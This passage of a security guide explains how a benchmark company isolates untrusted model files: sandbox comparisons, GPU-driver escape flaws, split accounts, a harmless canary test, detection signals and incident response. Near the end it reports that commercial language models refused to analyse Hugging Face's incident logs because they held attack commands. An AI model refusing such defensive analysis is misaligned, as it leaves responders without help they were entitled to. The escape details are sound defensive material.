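Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one server with their default settings. Three use microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start fast. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. Out of 28 checks for information about the host, Daytona leaked 10, including disk serial numbers, and gVisor leaked two. One microVM product leaked one, and the other two leaked none.

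A count of flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 includes four in runc, the program that starts most containers, and all four could let code escape to some degree. gVisor had three, none of them an escape. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, had two that could reach the host. These counts are too small to rank the three. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 flaws in the same period, and an ordinary container is exposed to every one that an unprivileged program can trigger. gVisor handles most system calls itself, and a virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker can use far fewer of these flaws to reach the host.

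A sandbox's settings and updates can matter as much as its type. Daytona starts every container in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual filter on system calls, and users can't restore the filter without changing the source code. E2B, a microVM product, came with a default Firecracker version that its developers had not changed for 399 days. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image can share one copy of its files on the host, so timing differences may leak information between them.

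#### What isolation costs

Most published speed figures come from people with a product or design to promote. gVisor's *Performance Guide* claims that gVisor doesn't slow pure computation, while *Faster Than runc*, from its competitor Edera, reports a 13% slowdown. Edera also reports a 4% slowdown for Kata Containers, which runs containers in light virtual machines, and 12–16% for Kata's disk access. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, measured 381 milliseconds to start a Docker container and 740 milliseconds more to start one of their own company's virtual machines. Starting a virtual machine for each of 300 models would therefore add less than four minutes a night.

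The slowdown also depends on the kind of work. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata served web pages more slowly than the other systems at almost every file size. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested programs that constantly request memory. gVisor was slower from the start, and busy neighbours on the same machine slowed ordinary containers but not Firecracker's microVMs. A model that computes on a GPU for ten minutes makes far fewer such requests than a web server, so the benchmark job would probably slow down less. Timing one night's run would show whether it does.

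#### How a GPU weakens the boundary

NVIDIA's container toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host to give containers access to a GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, published in July 2025, in which this helper accepted settings from the container image that could make it load an attacker's code. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it. The attack has to be in the image, so the flaw exposed platforms that run customers' images, but a hostile model that a team opens in its own image couldn't use it by itself. Ben Sasson's *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025) shows how an earlier flaw in the toolkit gave access from one container to a cloud provider's cluster credentials and customers' secrets.

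gVisor forwards a program's GPU calls to NVIDIA's driver on the host, as gVisor's *GPU Support* explains. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that this doesn't protect against every flaw in the driver and advises against letting sandboxed jobs take turns on one card. The service's microVMs don't support GPUs at all. NVIDIA advertises its OpenShell sandbox as keeping all file, network and system-call limits when a user adds a GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026). That is plausible, since the limits are separate mechanisms, but the program can still attack the driver.

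With GPU passthrough, a virtual machine controls a whole GPU and runs the driver itself, so a flaw in the driver gives an attacker control of only that virtual machine. *MaLV-OS* (2025) measured 13% more training time on average with passthrough. The host should reset the GPU between jobs, because the GPU's memory may still hold data from the last one.

The benchmark company should use a fresh cloud machine with its own GPU for each model. Most cloud machines are virtual, so a team that rents GPUs is probably already paying for passthrough. Models small enough to run without a GPU can run in gVisor or a microVM. An ordinary container is acceptable for models from known publishers if the limits on keys and connections are in place.

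### The nightly job after the controls

The company now divides the job among several accounts. A download account fetches each model at one exact commit without opening any files. A loading account runs the model on a fresh machine with no network access and saves its answers as text. A grading account compares these with the expected answers, and a publishing account holds a token that can change only the scores page. Only the scheduler account can start machines, and it never opens an artifact. No account can write to the production bucket, because benchmarking never required it.

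The training job also gets its own image. The grader and publisher use another small one, since a hostile package in the loader's image would otherwise run beside the publishing token. The loaders are the same as before, so this version of the table leaves them out:

| Rank | Artifact | Who can write it | Open routes | Service identity | Reach | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Container image | Publishers of the pinned packages; staff who can replace the image | Custom code | Loading account | Each disposable machine in turn | A bad package alters every model's answers |
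| 1= | Task file | The team, which keeps a reviewed copy | Expressions; custom code | Loading and grading accounts | Disposable machines; the benchmark's scores | A reviewer misses a hostile scoring function |
| 1= | Dataset | Its publisher, until the team pins and converts a version | Memory error | Conversion account | One disposable machine; the test questions | False questions or answers distort every score |
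| 4= | Custom code | Anyone with a hub account | Custom code | Loading account | One disposable machine | False answers for that model; escape through the hypervisor |
| 4= | Weights | Anyone with a hub account | Deserialisation if the file is pickle; memory error | Loading account | One disposable machine | As for custom code |
| 4= | Configuration | Anyone with a hub account | Expressions or function names | Loading account | One disposable machine | As for custom code |

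Most of the attack routes are still open, so a hostile model's code will still run, but on a machine that has no keys or network access and that the scheduler deletes when the test ends. The dataset now ranks joint first instead of last because the scores are the most valuable thing an attacker can still reach, and changing the questions affects every score.

The largest remaining danger not listed in the table is the scheduler, which can still start machines at the company's expense. It should accept only a short status code from a loading machine.

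### An acceptance test

A harmless model can show whether the limits work. The team plants a file with a made-up secret in the loader's image, readable only by root, and sets up a server that records every connection. It then adds this file to a test model as custom code:

```python
# modeling_canary.py: runs when the loader imports it
import socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
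        print(name, "SUCCEEDED")
    except OSError as error:
        print(name, "failed:", type(error).__name__)

attempt("secret", lambda: open("/opt/canary/secret.txt").read())
attempt("network", lambda: socket.create_connection(
    ("192.0.2.10", 443), timeout=3).close())
```

The address stands for the team's own server. The code sends no data and doesn't print the secret. Both attempts should fail, and each should raise an alert:

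| Attempt | Expected block | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy secret | `PermissionError` | A file alert that names the job, the program and the path |
| Contact the controlled address | An error, and no entry in the server's log | A network alert that names the job and the address |

`FileNotFoundError` means the secret isn't where the test expects it, so the result doesn't show whether the limits work. Likewise, the network attempt could fail just because the server is down. To rule out both problems, the team should run the same model once on a spare machine without the limits, where both attempts should succeed.

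The alerts are harder to get right than the blocks. If the loading machine has no network connection, nothing reaches the firewall, so a monitor on that machine has to record the failed call and raise the alert. A monitor on the host can't see which files a program opens inside a virtual machine. The work is done when both blocks hold and both alerts reach a named person within an agreed time, say ten minutes.

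The test should go into the nightly list of models, because someone will later change a firewall rule or replace the monitor. If the alerts don't arrive one night, the job should stop. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes the same idea as injecting artificial events to catch controls that have failed silently. A second version of the test, with a host name in place of the IP address, checks whether the machine can look up names.

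### Events that show a load has turned into execution

Loading a model normally means reading its files, using memory and computing. Elastic lists events that don't belong in such work:

| Where | Suspicious event | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | The loader starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder | Some libraries compile code when they first run |
| Files | A read of cloud keys, a cluster token or another process's environment | The platform's own start-up script |
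| Network | A call to the metadata service or to a host never seen before | A new download server |
| Cluster and cloud | A request to list secrets, check permissions or create a privileged container | An administrator's script that uses the same account |

Code inside the Python process can copy a key from memory without starting a program or opening a file. A monitor's process and file records would then show no trace of the copying, so the cloud provider's logs are worth collecting even for monitored machines.

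Each event alone may look too minor to investigate. According to SANS, a security training organisation, no single early probe in the July intrusion was serious enough for anyone to have acted on it. Hugging Face noticed the attack by linking such signals, using a language model to sort them.

Linking events is easier when each machine runs only one model. Suppose that three kinds of weak signal each appear by chance in 1% of harmless loads. With 300 loads a night, they produce about nine alerts, and people will soon ignore them. If the signals are independent, the chance that one load shows at least two of them is

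3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one false alarm every eleven nights, which is rare enough to justify waking someone for each one. Real signals are not fully independent, because a library that compiles code both starts programs and writes files. The team can exclude such known combinations one at a time.

The count should include failed attempts, because an intruder exploring from an account with few permissions will be refused repeatedly. A fake cloud key gives a clearer signal than any of these, and is also useful on notebook servers.

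### After a hostile artifact has run

The team should first disconnect the machine from the network and stop the queue so that no other machine loads the same file. A copy of the disk and memory preserves evidence. The team should replace keys only after isolating the machine, because otherwise the intruder may steal the new ones too.

Next, the team has to cancel and replace every credential in the load's inventory row, including those that the machine could have requested from the metadata service. Temporary cloud credentials may need a separate command to end their sessions. The team should make these changes from a different machine and then search the logs for any use of the old credentials since the load.

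SANS advises rebuilding from known-good images instead of trying to work out everything the attacker did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) likewise credits mass credential replacement and the practice of replacing machines rather than repairing them. An image built after the hostile artifact was loaded isn't known to be good if the account that loaded the artifact could change the image.

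Copies of a hostile file take the longest to trace. A search by hash misses converted, compressed and fine-tuned versions, so the team has to follow its records from the original file to everything made from it. If any safetensors weights were converted from a hostile pickle, the team should remake them from a trusted source. It should be equally suspicious of anything else the account that loaded the file could write to after the load, including other people's models.

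When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial language models, they unexpectedly refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A large platform should have such a model ready, but a small team with one affected machine can read the logs itself.

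Before the controls, responding to a hostile artifact in the nightly job meant dealing with the hub token, the cloud role, every model in the production bucket and the machines that had loaded them. With the controls in place, the company deletes one machine, discards one score, blocks the artifact's hash and reports the repository. It should still check the scheduler's logs in case the code escaped.

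### Does this slow research down?

A separate account, a download list and a machine without internet access are inconvenient for a researcher who wants to try a new model quickly. Models that fetch a second repository while loading will fail until someone adds it to the downloader's list. Researchers can no longer install a missing package in the middle of an experiment, and debugging on a temporary machine is annoying.

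Computing overhead is a weaker argument against these limits. A light virtual machine adds about a second of start-up time, and *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, notes that Amazon already uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate. Most of the delay comes from setting up the limits by hand for each project, and a shared tool can remove that delay. A researcher would type one command with the name of a model and get a folder of results, or a terminal on the loading machine.

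One team can build the loading account, the metadata block, the downloader, the container settings, the machine template, the alerts and the acceptance test once for the whole company. Each project's team still has to decide which data a job may read, whether to accept custom code and who responds to an alert. If those decisions are built into the shared tool, every project will get the permissions that the most demanding one needs.

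The full set of protections is for strangers' models, pickle files and automated jobs. Researchers can open safetensors weights from an established publisher in an ordinary container with no keys, as long as they load no custom code, because a new machine each time would add little protection. The company should also watch for loads that bypass the tool, such as direct downloads from the hub that appear in its network logs. If many researchers avoid the tool, it is probably too slow or lacks something they need, and fixing that will reduce bypassing more than another rule would.
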